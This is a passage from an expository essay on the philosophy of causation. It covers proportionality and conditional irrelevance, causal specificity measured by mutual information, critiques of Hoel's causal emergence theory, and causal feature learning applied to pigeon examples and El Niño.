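Franklin-Hall asked about a single peck, but Woodward's reply concerns what makes the pigeon peck in general. He grants that if a red target alone caused a particular peck, it is arguably irrelevant to explaining that peck that tickling would also have worked. Blanchard therefore gives a reply for single events. On the interventionist view, we explain an event by identifying interventions that would have changed it. The red claim includes everything in the scarlet–cyan claim, because changing a target to cyan is one way of making it not red, and it covers many other changes too. But the lumped claim omits something we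 learn from the red claim, which is that changing only the target's colour would have prevented the peck. The lumped claim tells us only that the pigeon would not have pecked if an intervention had ruled out red targets, food and tickling together, which is compatible with the pigeon having pecked because someone fed it. We can therefore prefer red to scarlet–cyan without having to prefer the lumped variable to red.

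These replies deal with the pigeon, but they do not give a general rule for when to merge causes. Rubenstein points out that Woodward's reply needs precise criteria for what counts as one intervention or one pathway. Suppose, to adapt one of Rubenstein's examples, that the pigeon's brain processes dark and light shades of red very differently. A single target cannot be both dark and light, so independent settability gives us no reason to use two variables. But an injury might disable only the response to dark shades, so there are two pathways that can break separately. By P*, we should distinguish dark from light red if we want to cover what happens after such injuries, and otherwise we need not. This seems sensible, but it makes the right amount of detail depend on which breakdowns we choose to consider.

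Another way to exclude lumped variables is to require that variables correspond to natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. Rubenstein describes a problem case for this approach, in which a pigeon has learned to peck at red things and yellow things, and physicists discover that all and only red or yellow objects reflect a special kind of photon, which the pigeon's eye cannot distinguish from other photons. "Red or yellow" would then pick out a fairly natural property, but it would seem no better as a cause of the pecking than it did before the discovery.

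### When can we ignore the details?

The red variable can replace a long list of shades because, once we know that the target is red, the shade makes no further difference. Woodward calls this relation conditional irrelevance. Fine-grained variables are irrelevant to a target, conditional on some coarse variables, if:

1. Interventions on the coarse variables can change the target.
2. Interventions on the fine-grained variables can change it too.
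3. Once interventions have fixed the values of the coarse variables, no further intervention on the fine-grained variables that is consistent with those values changes the target.

Changing the shade from scarlet to cyan stops the pigeon's pecking, so shade is relevant. But as long as the target stays red, changing scarlet to crimson or any other red has no effect. Because the definition refers to interventions, a statistical association is not enough to establish conditional irrelevance. The causal partition expresses the same idea formally by grouping microstates that have the same effect on the target variable when someone sets them.

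Woodward's other example is a gas. Describing the exact state of 10²³ molecules takes about 6 × 10²³ numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. But the temperature and volume of a fixed quantity of gas are almost always enough to explain its pressure. Once they are fixed, it makes almost no difference how the molecules are arranged. One exception would be a gas whose molecules all moved back and forth along the same line, which would exert no pressure on the side walls of its container. But Woodward notes that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, which means that a microstate chosen at random has zero probability of being one of them.

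Conditional irrelevance permits us to use the coarse variables but does not require it. According to P*, explaining the pressure by temperature and volume is no better or worse than explaining it by the individual molecules, because both explanations capture the same dependence.

Woodward cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who discuss a simple computer model that reproduces the flow of real fluids while omitting most details of how their constituents behave. They remark that if such details always mattered, we would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. Some systems, though, may have no coarse variables that make the details irrelevant. A coarse explanation of such a system would be inadequate, however much we needed one.

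Some cases are intermediate. Woodward thinks it plausible that neurobiological variables affect many psychological phenomena even when we hold the psychological variables fixed. If so, an explanation that combines both kinds of variable would be better than a purely psychological one. *Autonomy generalised* builds on his account and allows for partial autonomy, where only some lower-level details still matter.

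Conditional irrelevance is stronger than multiple realisability, which requires only that some different microstates realise the same value of a macrovariable. Total cholesterol and the difference LDL − HDL are both multiply realisable, since many pairs of LDL and HDL values give the same total or the same difference. But in the invented model of heart disease, only the difference makes the separate values conditionally irrelevant, because patients with the same total can have different risks. So to know whether we can ignore the details, we have to check whether all the realisations of each value have the same effect on the target.

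### Must a cause be proportional?

McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* defends the more demanding view that a variable must be proportional to its effect to count as a cause. On this view, the red variable is a genuine cause of the pigeon's pecking. A variable with a value for every shade is causally relevant to the pecking but not a genuine cause of it, because some changes in shade make no difference.

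McDonald keeps condition P and answers the objection about scarlet and cyan by restricting which variables we may use. A variable's values must be exhaustive, meaning that the thing it describes always has at least one of them, and exclusive, meaning that it never has more than one. This exhaustivity requirement is much weaker than Franklin-Hall's, because a colour variable has to cover the colours that the target could have had, but not food or tickling.

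The context determines which colours the target could have been. Suppose it is a paint chip from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint. These are then the only relevant possibilities, so the scarlet–cyan variable is exhaustive, and it is true that the pigeon pecked because the chip was scarlet. If the chip could have been any colour, the variable is not exhaustive and we can't use it.

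Critics object that strictly requiring proportionality would make many ordinary causal claims false. Most people would say that drinking hemlock caused Socrates' death. But he would also have died if he had eaten hemlock leaves, so consuming hemlock, rather than drinking it, seems to be the proportional cause.

McDonald replies that in an ordinary context the relevant alternative to drinking hemlock is not drinking it, and Socrates dies if he drinks it and survives if he doesn't. Even if eating the leaves is a relevant possibility, he could have both eaten and drunk hemlock. The values of a single variable must be mutually exclusive, so eating and drinking need separate variables. If we hold fixed that he ate none, whether he died depends on whether he drank any.

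The result changes if Socrates had to consume hemlock and his jailer could afford either the drink or the leaves but not both. In that case, McDonald accepts that consuming hemlock was the cause and drinking it was not, and argues that common sense agrees. On this account, if "consuming" also seems better in the original story, that is because the claim about consuming is more stable, meaning that it holds in a wider range of situations.

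Neil McDonnell and Brad Weslake deny that such judgements depend on context, since people agree about these examples even though the stories leave out most details. McDonald answers that people fill in the missing details in the same way. They assume, as in any conversation, that the speaker has mentioned everything relevant, so they don't consider hemlock leaves unless someone brings them up.

This account is plausible for the hemlock example but harder to apply to Shapiro and Sober's function. The values 3 and 22 exclude each other, so we cannot assign them to separate variables as we did with eating and drinking. If every value of X is a relevant possibility, the demanding view implies that X is causally relevant to Y but does not cause it, only because two values of X have the same result. That is hard to accept when anyone could use X to control Y. P* avoids this consequence because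 it only ranks claims that have passed the minimal test.

### Relative to which target?

We can apply P* only after specifying a target, because the target determines which differences our causal claims must account for. Woodward notes that once we fix a gas's temperature and other thermodynamic variables, the quantum-mechanical details of its molecules are irrelevant to many aspects of its behavior. But we need those details to explain its specific heat, the heat required to warm a given quantity of it by one degree. Similarly, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which treats a nerve cell as an electrical circuit, shows when the cell will fire and how the voltage across its membrane affects the shape of the signal, but not how the molecules of the membrane's ion channels make them open and close.

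How well the red variable works also depends on its target. Suppose the pigeon pecks harder at brighter reds. The variable still captures everything about how colour affects whether the bird pecks, but it leaves out how colour affects the force of the peck, because two values are too few to account for a target with many.

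## How finely should a cause control its effect?

A radio has an on/off switch and a tuning dial. Both pass the minimal test for causation, since changing either one changes what a listener hears. But the switch only controls whether she hears anything, while the dial lets her choose among many stations. Woodward calls a causal relation specific to the degree that it works like the dial, with many possible values of the cause producing different values of the effect.

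Woodward takes this idea from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Causation as Influence* (2000), Lewis argued that one event influences another if many slight changes to whether, when or how the first occurs would change whether, when or how the second occurs. Lewis used influence to explain what causation is, while Woodward uses it to compare relations that are already causal. In the ideal case, each value of the cause produces a different value of the effect, and every value of the effect results from some value of the cause. A switch meets both conditions if the only effects we distinguish are sound and silence, so Woodward also requires the cause and effect to each have many values. Shapiro and Sober's function falls short of this ideal because it gives the same result for 3 and 22, so it gives less control, though it is still causal.

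Woodward developed the idea of specificity to address a problem in biology. To make a protein, a cell first copies a stretch of DNA into RNA, using an enzyme called RNA polymerase, and then translates the RNA into a chain of amino acids. The cell needs both the DNA and the polymerase, and some philosophers of biology concluded that nothing justifies treating genes as special among the many causes of an organism's traits. Specificity is a reason to distinguish DNA from polymerase. Changing the DNA sequence in many different ways produces many different chains, whereas changing the amount of polymerase mostly affects how much protein the cell makes. But DNA is not the only cause that helps determine which protein results. In animals and plants, other molecules cut pieces out of the RNA copy and join the rest, and different cuts can lead to different proteins.

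### One cause, one effect

Biologists and doctors also call a cause specific if it has only one effect of a given kind, and that effect has no other cause. Smoking is unspecific in this sense because it causes many diseases. This kind of specificity differs from fine-grained control. A light switch may affect just one lamp, but it has only two positions. The dose of a hormone may control many processes, each of them finely.

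Having a single effect matters for experiments, because an intervention should change the cause without changing the target by some other route. In an example Woodward mentions, which goes back to John Locke, pounding an almond changes its colour, but it also changes so much else that it is a poor way to study the colour's effects.

For practical purposes, though, a cause with many effects may be the best one to act on. Smoking is a good target for public health partly because nearly all its effects are bad. Insulin makes organs take up glucose, promotes the synthesis of fatty acids and inhibits their breakdown. Together, these effects put the body into a state for storing energy. Weber argues in *Coherent Causal Control* that such causes are important because their effects fit together, which neither kind of specificity captures. A hormone that stimulated the synthesis and the breakdown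 of fatty acids at the same time could control each just as finely, but it would be useless for storing energy.

### Measuring control in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed to measure fine-grained control by the mutual information between a cause and its effect when interventions set the cause. If C is the cause and E the effect, the measure is

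I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C),

where H(E) is our uncertainty about the effect before we learn how someone set the cause, and H(E | C) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Because interventions set C, a correlation due to a common cause adds nothing.

Suppose a dial has four equally likely settings, and each brings in a different station. Before we know the setting, the four stations are equally likely, so H(E) is 2 bits. Knowing the setting removes all of that uncertainty, so the specificity is also 2 bits. If two settings bring in one station and the other two bring in another, H(E) and the specificity are both 1 bit. A faulty dial can also reduce the specificity to 1 bit. If each of the four settings brings in either its own station or the next one along, with equal probability, H(E) is still 2 bits, but 1 bit of uncertainty remains after we learn the setting. So control can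 be lost because different settings have the same effect or because one setting has several possible effects.

The genetic code illustrates the first kind of loss. DNA specifies each amino acid by a codon, a sequence of three letters. The 64 codons encode only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. If we choose a codon uniformly at random, the choice has 6 bits of entropy but only about 4.2 bits of mutual information with the result. With the DNA held fixed, the presence or absence of a polymerase can give at most 1 bit, far less than the choice of all the codons in a gene, which typically has hundreds.

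Griffiths and colleagues stress that a cause's specificity is not well defined until we give a probability to each of its values. The dial with four settings and four stations scores 2 bits if the settings are equally likely. If the radio's owner leaves it on one station 97 per cent of the time and uses each of the others 1 per cent of the time, the dial scores only 0.24 bits, even though the radio itself has not changed.

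The choice of probabilities can reverse a comparison between causes. In a culture of genetically identical cells, the DNA sequence does not vary, so it scores zero if we weight interventions by how often each sequence actually occurs. The amount of polymerase may vary between cells and so score higher. If we instead give every possible sequence equal weight, DNA scores far higher. The actual frequencies help explain the differences among these cells, while equal weights are more informative about what an experimenter could achieve by changing the DNA.

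Sometimes the presence of one protein triggers the growth of an entire body part. Biologists call such a cause permissive rather than instructive, because the cells already contain the instructions for building the part. Woodward suggested that specificity could explain this distinction. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, tested this suggestion on a model of development and found that comparing the specificity of two causes was not enough. He argues that we have to analyse how the two causes interact.

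### Effective information

So far the cause and the effect have been separate variables. *Quantifying Causal Emergence Shows That Macro Can Beat Micro* (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, 2013) applies the same kind of measure to a whole system, taking its present state as the cause and its next state as the effect. The measure, effective information, is the mutual information between these two states when an experimenter sets the system to each of its possible present states with equal probability. The paper then compares coarser descriptions of the system, which merge some of its states. It defines causal emergence as a coarser description having more effective information than the original, and takes the description with the most effective information to be the right scale for a causal analysis.

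Consider a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three states, each with probability 1/3. If it is in state 4, it always stays there.

If we set the system to each state with probability 1/4, all four next states are equally likely, so H(E) is 2 bits. Setting it to state 1, 2 or 3 leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next state, while setting it to state 4 leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 3/4 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, and the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

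If we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state M, the system stays in whichever state it starts in, M or 4. If we set it to M or 4 with probability 1/2 each, H(E) is 1 bit and no uncertainty remains once we know which we chose. The effective information has risen to 1 bit, even though the coarse description leaves out detail.

Hoel (2016) explains such gains by an analogy with communication. Engineers can send messages more reliably over a noisy channel by choosing a good code, and a coarse description helps in a similar way by leaving out differences that are lost in the noise. He concludes that a coarse description of a system can be more informative than a fully detailed one.

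But the two calculations gave the interventions different probabilities. Giving M a probability of 1/2 means giving each of states 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 1/6, since Hoel's theory divides an intervention on a merged state equally among its members. If we use these weights without merging any states, states 1 to 4 have probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. The next state then has the same four probabilities, so H(E) is 1.79 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1/2 × 1.58 = 0.79 bits, and the difference is exactly 1 bit.

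| Description | Probabilities of the interventions | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Four states | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| M and 4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Four states | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit |

Whenever merging states raises effective information, the rise comes from changing the weights on the underlying interventions. If those weights stay the same, merging states can never increase the mutual information, by a standard theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. The coarse description suggests a more informative set of experiments, but a scientist using the fine description could carry out the same ones.

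### Merging states that behave differently

In *Causal Emergence*, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022) regard equal weights as an artificial addition to the system. They compare maximum effective information to the capacity of a communication channel, which is the most information a sender could transmit with the best choice of inputs. An inexperienced sender may transmit much less, and a natural system may never visit its states with the frequencies the theory requires. Hoel had anticipated part of this objection, replying that the experimenter's interventions only reveal a causal structure that already exists and that nature may sometimes supply inputs with a suitable distribution. Eberhardt and Lee answer that whether nature does so is an empirical question, so the theory describes potential rather than actual causal emergence.

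Eberhardt and Lee mainly object to which states the theory merges. In the four-state example, merging is harmless because states 1, 2 and 3 behave identically. But maximising effective information can also merge states that have different effects. An intervention on the merged state is then ambiguous, like an intervention on total cholesterol. Averaging over the members with equal weights hides this ambiguity, as if every change in total cholesterol consisted of equal changes in LDL and HDL. Eberhardt and Lee find this averaging arbitrary. Setting a thermostat puts the air in a room into one particular microstate, and there is no reason to suppose that that microstate's effects match an average over every possible arrangement of the molecules, including very uneven ones.

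They also show that the result can depend on the length of the time step. If we find the best coarse description for one step and then run it for two, we may get a different description than if we had looked at two steps from the start.

An invented example shows both problems. A machine is quiet, noisy or broken. A quiet machine is equally likely to be quiet or noisy a month later. A noisy machine has a 30 per cent chance of being broken a month later, and is otherwise equally likely to be quiet or noisy. A broken machine stays broken. We can keep the three states separate, or merge "quiet" and "noisy" into "working".

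| Time step | Effective information, three states | Effective information, working or broken | Risk of breaking if quiet | Risk of breaking if noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.69 bits | 0.68 bits | 0% | 30% |
| Two months | 0.47 bits | 0.52 bits | 15% | 40.5% |

According to the theory, someone who checks the machine every month should keep three states, while someone who checks it every two months should use only two. But over two months, a noisy machine is far more likely to break than a quiet one. The effect of "setting the machine to working" on whether it breaks therefore depends on whether it is set to noisy or quiet, and an owner who relied on the coarse description would miss a good reason to repair a noisy machine.

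Eberhardt and Lee would instead merge states only if they have the same effects, or nearly the same. They would also choose the level of detail separately for cause and effect. Effective information does not allow this because it uses the same set of states for both. For example, we may need a precise description of a kick to predict exactly where the football will enter the goal, but a much coarser one is enough for a goalkeeper who only needs to know whether to dive left or right.

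### Hoel's replies

Hoel has since conceded part of the criticism. In his post *Now published*, he writes that the mathematics of the original theory had "holes and flaws", and his later work no longer relies on effective information.

One reply is that causal emergence does not depend on that particular measure. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) examined over a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. They found cases of causal emergence with every measure, and effective information was the most conservative. They explain the agreement by showing that the measures combine sufficiency, which is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity, which is one minus the probability of the effect when something other than the cause occurs.

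Merging outcomes tends to raise sufficiency automatically, because a system is at least as likely to end up in a group of states as in any one of them. In the four-state example, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/3, but M leads to M with probability 1. If several measures all give the coarse cause higher scores for this reason, their agreement does not show that it is stronger in any sense we should care about.

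Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, makes a more fundamental change. He accepts that a theory of causal emergence should not depend on equal weights, and replaces effective information with a score built from determinism and specificity. For a description with n states,

- determinism = 1 − H(E | C) / log₂ n, which is high when each state has a predictable successor;
- specificity = H(E) / log₂ n, which is high when different states lead to different successors.

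The score is determinism plus specificity minus 1. Hoel's "specificity" is thus only one component of the fine-grained control that Griffiths and colleagues measure.

Hoel still recommends equal weights at each scale. He argues that to find out how a light switch affects a bulb, we compare "up" with "down" without weighting them by the number of atoms in each arrangement. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) compare this to running a separate randomised trial at each scale. But Hoel claims that causal emergence no longer requires equal weights. He gives a case in which the score rises even though the weights at both scales come from the frequencies observed in the system, so that each coarse weight is the sum of the corresponding fine weights.

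The claim is correct, but a little algebra shows why. The terms combine to give

score = (H(E) − H(E | C)) / log₂ n,

which is the mutual information divided by the most that n states could carry. In the four-state example, if we keep a weight of 1/4 on each state, M has a weight of 3/4, and the mutual information is 0.81 bits both before and after merging. The score nevertheless rises from 0.81/2 = 0.41 to 0.81/1 = 0.81. With fixed weights, the mutual information cannot rise, so any gain in the score must come from dividing by a smaller number. Hoel has removed the dependence on a change of weights by rewarding descriptions for having fewer states.

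Dividing the bits a cause carries by the most it could carry may be reasonable if we want to know how efficiently a description uses its states, but the result no longer measures how finely a cause controls its effect. A reliable on/off switch carries 1 bit out of a possible 1, so it scores 1. A dial with eight settings, each equally likely to bring in its own station or the next one, gives more control because it carries 2 bits, but it scores only 0.67 because it could carry 3.

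Hoel's 2025 theory handles the separate problem of ambiguity better than the original does. Before comparing scores, he discards every coarse description that is not dynamically consistent. A consistent description predicts the same movements between coarse states as the fine description does, from every starting state. This test, which does not use the new score, rules out the ambiguous variable that merges "quiet" and "noisy", because the merged description gives a quiet machine a 15 per cent risk of breaking in the first month when its real risk is zero. The test permits merging states 1, 2 and 3 in the four-state example.

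The original theory also selected only one scale, although scientists successfully study brains, for example, at the level of both cells and whole regions. Hoel (2026) lists this among the theory's faults in *Quantifying emergent complexity*. Hoel's 2025 version credits several scales, but only along a single path from fine to coarse. Jansma and Hoel extend the theory to all possible ways of merging states, of which a system of eight states has 4,140. They credit each description with the amount by which its score exceeds the best score among the finer descriptions below it. In a system with one source state, two states that form a cycle and two sink states, only 5 of the 52 descriptions receive any credit, and the one that receives the most groups the states into source, cycle and sink.

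Jansma and Hoel say that the new formalism escapes earlier mathematical criticisms, but they also drop the consistency test. They report that the test made no significant difference to their results, but they don't show the data. It would make a difference for the machine. With equal weights and a time step of one month, the score is 0.44 for the three states and 0.68 for "working" and "broken". Without the test, the merged description would receive credit even though quiet machines never break within a month and 30 per cent of noisy ones do.

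## How can macrovariables be learned from data?

Causal feature learning builds macrovariables from measurements of many microvariables, such as the pixels of images. It uses Eberhardt and Lee's rule that we should merge states only if they have the same effects. Eberhardt developed the method with Krzysztof Chalupka and Pietro Perona before his work with Lee.

Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, gives the example of a neuroscientist who notices that a neuron responds to some pictures of people. She tries pictures with different poses, or with parts of the body hidden, and eventually concludes that the neuron responds to female faces. But she can test only features she has thought of. Chalupka wants an algorithm to propose the features and keep the number of experiments small.

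### Observing an image and setting it

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) describes the simplest version, in which the target T has two values, such as whether or not a neuron fires. Hidden variables, H, influence which image appears. The image influences T, and some of the hidden variables may too. To rule out T causing the image, the paper assumes that T takes its value after the image appears and that no part of the image represents T.

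An image can therefore predict T without causing it. Suppose, to invent an example, that a pigeon sees pictures on a screen. Each picture may or may not contain a horizontal bar (C = 1 or C = 0). For each picture, a computer also tosses a fair coin. On heads (H = 1), it adds a vertical bar and sounds a tone that the researchers can't hear. The horizontal bar and the tone each make the pigeon more likely to peck, but the vertical bar has no effect on it. The probability of a peck is

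P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4C + 0.3H.

The probability of a peck when we merely observe image i, and the probability when we set it, differ only in how they weight the hidden states:

- P(T | I = i) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(h | i)
- P(T | do(I = i)) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(h)

If a researcher sees a picture with only a vertical bar, the tone must have sounded, so the probability of a peck is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If she draws the vertical bar herself, the tone still sounds only half the time, so the probability is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the coefficient of H is 0.4 instead of 0.3.

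| Picture | Observed | Set | Observed, if H has coefficient 0.4 | Set, if H has coefficient 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both bars | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The observational partition groups images that predict the target equally well. With the original coefficient of 0.3, each picture is in its own class. The causal partition groups images by their effect on the target when someone sets the image, and it has only two classes, pictures with a horizontal bar and pictures without one. Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause as a macrovariable with one value for each class of the causal partition, so here it is whether the picture contains a horizontal bar. With real images, each class would contain a vast number of pictures, and the differences between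 pictures in the same class would be conditionally irrelevant to the target.

They also define a second macrovariable, the spurious correlate, which distinguishes the observational classes within each causal class. In this example, the spurious correlate is whether the picture contains a vertical bar. Together, the visual cause and the spurious correlate predict the target as well as the whole image does, and no variable with less entropy than the pair can do so. To intervene on the visual cause alone, a researcher has to replace the image with one that has a different value of the visual cause but the same value of the spurious correlate. This is sometimes impossible because the two features may involve the same pixels.

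The visual cause can still carry non-causal information. Suppose the screen is either all black or all white, the pigeon pecks more at white, and the tone usually accompanies white. Each image then forms its own class in both partitions, which leaves nothing for the spurious correlate to distinguish. But a white screen is also evidence that the tone has sounded, so the colour predicts pecking better than it would through its causal effect alone.

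### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

To find the causal partition directly, we would have to experiment on every image, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels. But in the pigeon example with the original coefficient, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational partition, meaning that we can obtain it by merging observational classes. This is true of almost all probability distributions, according to the Causal Coarsening Theorem.

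The last two columns of the table show an exception. The picture with only a vertical bar and the picture with only a horizontal bar both predict a peck with probability 0.5, so they belong to the same observational class, but their effects are 0.3 and 0.7. Merging observational classes can't produce the causal partition here, because this class already contains pictures with different effects.

"Almost all" means all except a set of Lebesgue measure zero (roughly, a set with no volume). Let a be the coefficient of C and b the coefficient of H. Exceptions occur only if a = b, which puts the two pictures with one bar in the same class, or if a = −b, which puts the blank picture and the picture with both bars in the same class. These equations describe two lines in the plane of possible values of a and b, and lines have no area.

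The proof extends this idea to any finite set of images. We can describe a distribution by the probabilities of the hidden states, of each image given each hidden state, and of the target given both. Two images with different effects predict the target equally well only if these probabilities satisfy a certain polynomial equation. Some choices of these probabilities violate the equation, and a polynomial equation that is not always true holds only on a set of measure zero. Since there are finitely many pairs of images, the exceptions for all pairs combined also have measure zero.

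Whether exceptions are rare depends on which distributions we count. In 2014, Chalupka and colleagues stated the theorem for all distributions that share a given observational partition. The pigeon example shows why this version fails. If the two pictures with one bar belong to the same observational class, then a = b, so the pictures have different effects unless a is zero. Exceptions are therefore typical among distributions with that observational partition. Chalupka's group later corrected the theorem, and *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) gives the corrected version. It holds two other partitions fixed: the causal partition, and one that groups images that are equally likely given each hidden state. Among distributions that share both, the exceptions have measure zero.

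We would learn very little from the theorem if we didn't hold the causal partition fixed. It is also a coincidence for two images to have exactly the same effect, so almost every distribution would put each image in its own class. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) accept that useful macrovariables in this strict sense exist only in a measure-zero set of cases. They conclude that scientists who use macrovariables must be assuming that the conditions hold at least approximately. So the theorem gives us no reason to expect useful macrovariables, though it can help us find them where they exist.

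Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, point out that a result about measure zero matters only if Lebesgue measure is a good guide to which distributions we are likely to meet. It may be a poor guide for a system that someone has tuned so that two influences balance exactly.

Near misses are a more common danger. If b is 0.39, the pictures with one bar predict a peck with probabilities 0.49 and 0.50. A researcher would need about 39,000 observations of each picture to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With fewer, she would probably put them in the same class, although their effects are about 0.3 and 0.7. We can't use the theorem to dismiss near misses because, unlike exact ties, they have positive volume.

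### One experiment for each class

If the theorem applies, researchers need only one experiment for each observational class. They set one image from the class and measure its effect on the target. They then assign this effect to every other image in the class and train a neural network on the results to predict the effects of new images. In the exceptional pigeon case, this procedure gives a wrong result without warning. A researcher who tested the picture with a vertical bar would assign an effect of 0.3 to the picture with a horizontal bar, whose real effect is 0.7. Testing a second image from each class would be an easy precaution, though it would not always expose the mistake.

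Chalupka and colleagues also use the network to learn a manipulator function, which takes an image and a desired causal class and finds the most similar image in that class. Choosing the most similar image is meant to avoid changing the spurious correlate by accident, but the function does not check whether the correlate has changed. In their experiments, they measured similarity by the Euclidean distance between the images' pixel values.

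A network's first attempts are often poor, because small changes to an image can alter the network's prediction without affecting a real perceiver. The researchers therefore train the function in rounds. In each round, an algorithm searches for altered images, balancing closeness to the original against the network's prediction of the desired effect. The researchers then show these images to the real perceiver, add its responses to the data, and retrain the network.

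An experiment called GRATING tested this on artificial images. As in the pigeon example, horizontal bars affected the target, while vertical bars only correlated with it through a hidden cause. In the first round, almost 40 per cent of the alterations did not have the intended effect. After twenty rounds, only about 6 per cent failed. By then the function had learned to add and remove horizontal bars while leaving vertical bars alone, and it changed fewer irrelevant pixels.

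A second experiment used handwritten digits, with whether people saw a particular digit in an image as the target. In each round, the researchers altered 10,000 images, for example to turn a 9 into a 0. Two hundred online workers then judged the results. Five people looked at each image, and the majority decided. The error rate fell each round, but the alterations grew larger, since making one digit look like another usually means changing whole strokes.

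The digit experiment tests the manipulator function but not the theorem. People label a digit because of the image someone chose to show them, so the labels already record the image's causal effect. There is no hidden cause, like the pigeon's tone, to create a spurious correlation. Only GRATING tests whether the method can separate a cause from a spurious correlate, and the researchers designed both the cause and the correlate in that experiment.

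### Learning the effect as well as the cause

In the examples so far, the researchers chose the target themselves. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) extends the method to cases in which nobody knows which features of the effect matter. For instance, a neuroscientist may show images and record from many neurons without knowing which patterns of activity to look for. The extended method groups two images together if they have the same effect on the recordings. It groups two recordings together if any given image is as likely to produce one as the other.

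To test this, they simulated 100 neurons. An image with a horizontal bar makes half of them fire together in a single pulse with probability 0.8. A vertical bar makes the same neurons fire rhythmically at 30 cycles per second, also with probability 0.8. The remaining neurons don't respond to images, but half the time they fire in a rhythm of their own.

From 10,000 images and recordings, the algorithm learned a cause with four values, for images with neither bar, only one, only the other, or both. It also learned an effect with four values, for recordings with neither response, only one, only the other, or both. Ordinary clustering, which groups recordings by how similar they look, would have split each class of recordings in two, depending on whether the unresponsive neurons were in rhythm.

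The learned effect does not show where an animal ends. All 100 neurons could belong to the same animal, but the variable leaves out the half that images don't affect. The researchers also decided beforehand that the pixels belong to the cause and the neurons to the effect. The method coarsens each side but does not determine which measurements belong on which side. It also does not find relations among many variables, as methods that learn whole coarse models do.

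We can sometimes coarsen further by considering only part of the effect. If we care only about the pulse, we can ignore vertical bars. A variable for vertical bars would be an ambiguous cause of the pulse, since an image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 if it also has a horizontal bar, and 0 otherwise. Chalupka and colleagues call a coarser cause and effect "subsidiary" if each value of the cause has an unambiguous effect and different values have different effects.

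The horizontal bar and the pulse form one subsidiary pair, and the vertical bar and the rhythm form another. The two pairs do not interact, so an image with both bars produces both responses with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Almost no systems have subsidiary causes, so Chalupka and colleagues regard separate pairs like these as strong evidence of separate physical mechanisms.

Their rule for grouping effects is harder to defend than their rule for grouping causes. Suppose one response is always exactly twice as likely as another, whatever image the animal sees. The image then makes no difference to which of the two occurs, but the rule keeps them apart because their probabilities are unequal. The rule can also merge effects that have nothing in common except their probabilities. In an example from Kinney and Watson, people with any given smoking habit are as likely to die before 50 as after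 90, so the rule merges these into a single outcome that hardly anyone would want to use.

### Finding El Niño

Chalupka and colleagues first applied the method to real data in their study of El Niño, a warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that recurs every three to seven years and disrupts weather around the world. La Niña is the corresponding cooling. El Niño is usually defined as a period of three months when the sea in a particular region is more than 0.5°C warmer than normal. They reasoned that if El Niño is more than a convention, an algorithm should be able to find it in the relation between winds and sea temperatures without any record of when it occurred.

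Their data were 13,140 maps of east–west winds over the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014 and the same number of maps of sea temperature, each with 495 values. Estimating the probability of every temperature map given every wind map is very hard with so many values, so they trained a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map, and grouped wind maps that led to similar predictions. They then grouped temperature maps by how common similar maps were in each class of winds. They chose to use four classes of winds and four of temperatures, a choice they describe as rather arbitrary.

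One of the four temperature classes resembled El Niño and another La Niña. About 75 per cent of the maps in the El Niño class showed temperatures at least 0.5°C above normal in the region used to define these events, and about 85 per cent of those in the La Niña class showed temperatures at least 0.5°C below normal there. The El Niño class appeared only when winds near the equator were unusually westerly. When they were, the sea was in the El Niño class a quarter of the time and in a class with warm water off the American coast the rest of the time.

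Two comparisons by Chalupka and colleagues suggest that the relation between winds and temperatures mattered to this result. Ordinary clustering of the maps never picked out El Niño and La Niña more precisely than their method did, even with 16 classes. When they shuffled the dates, so that winds no longer matched temperatures, all four wind classes predicted nearly the same temperatures, and no temperature class corresponded to El Niño.

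However, the network predicts only the average temperature map for each wind pattern, and patterns with the same average may lead to different distributions. If one pattern always led to a temperature of 26°C and another led to 24°C or 28°C with equal probability, the algorithm would merge them. The researchers judged this less risky than trying to estimate the full distributions.

The maps also provide less independent data than their number suggests. Each map shows an average over a week that overlaps with the next map's week, so neighbouring maps are nearly identical. If El Niño recurs every three to seven years, 36 years contain only about five to twelve occurrences.

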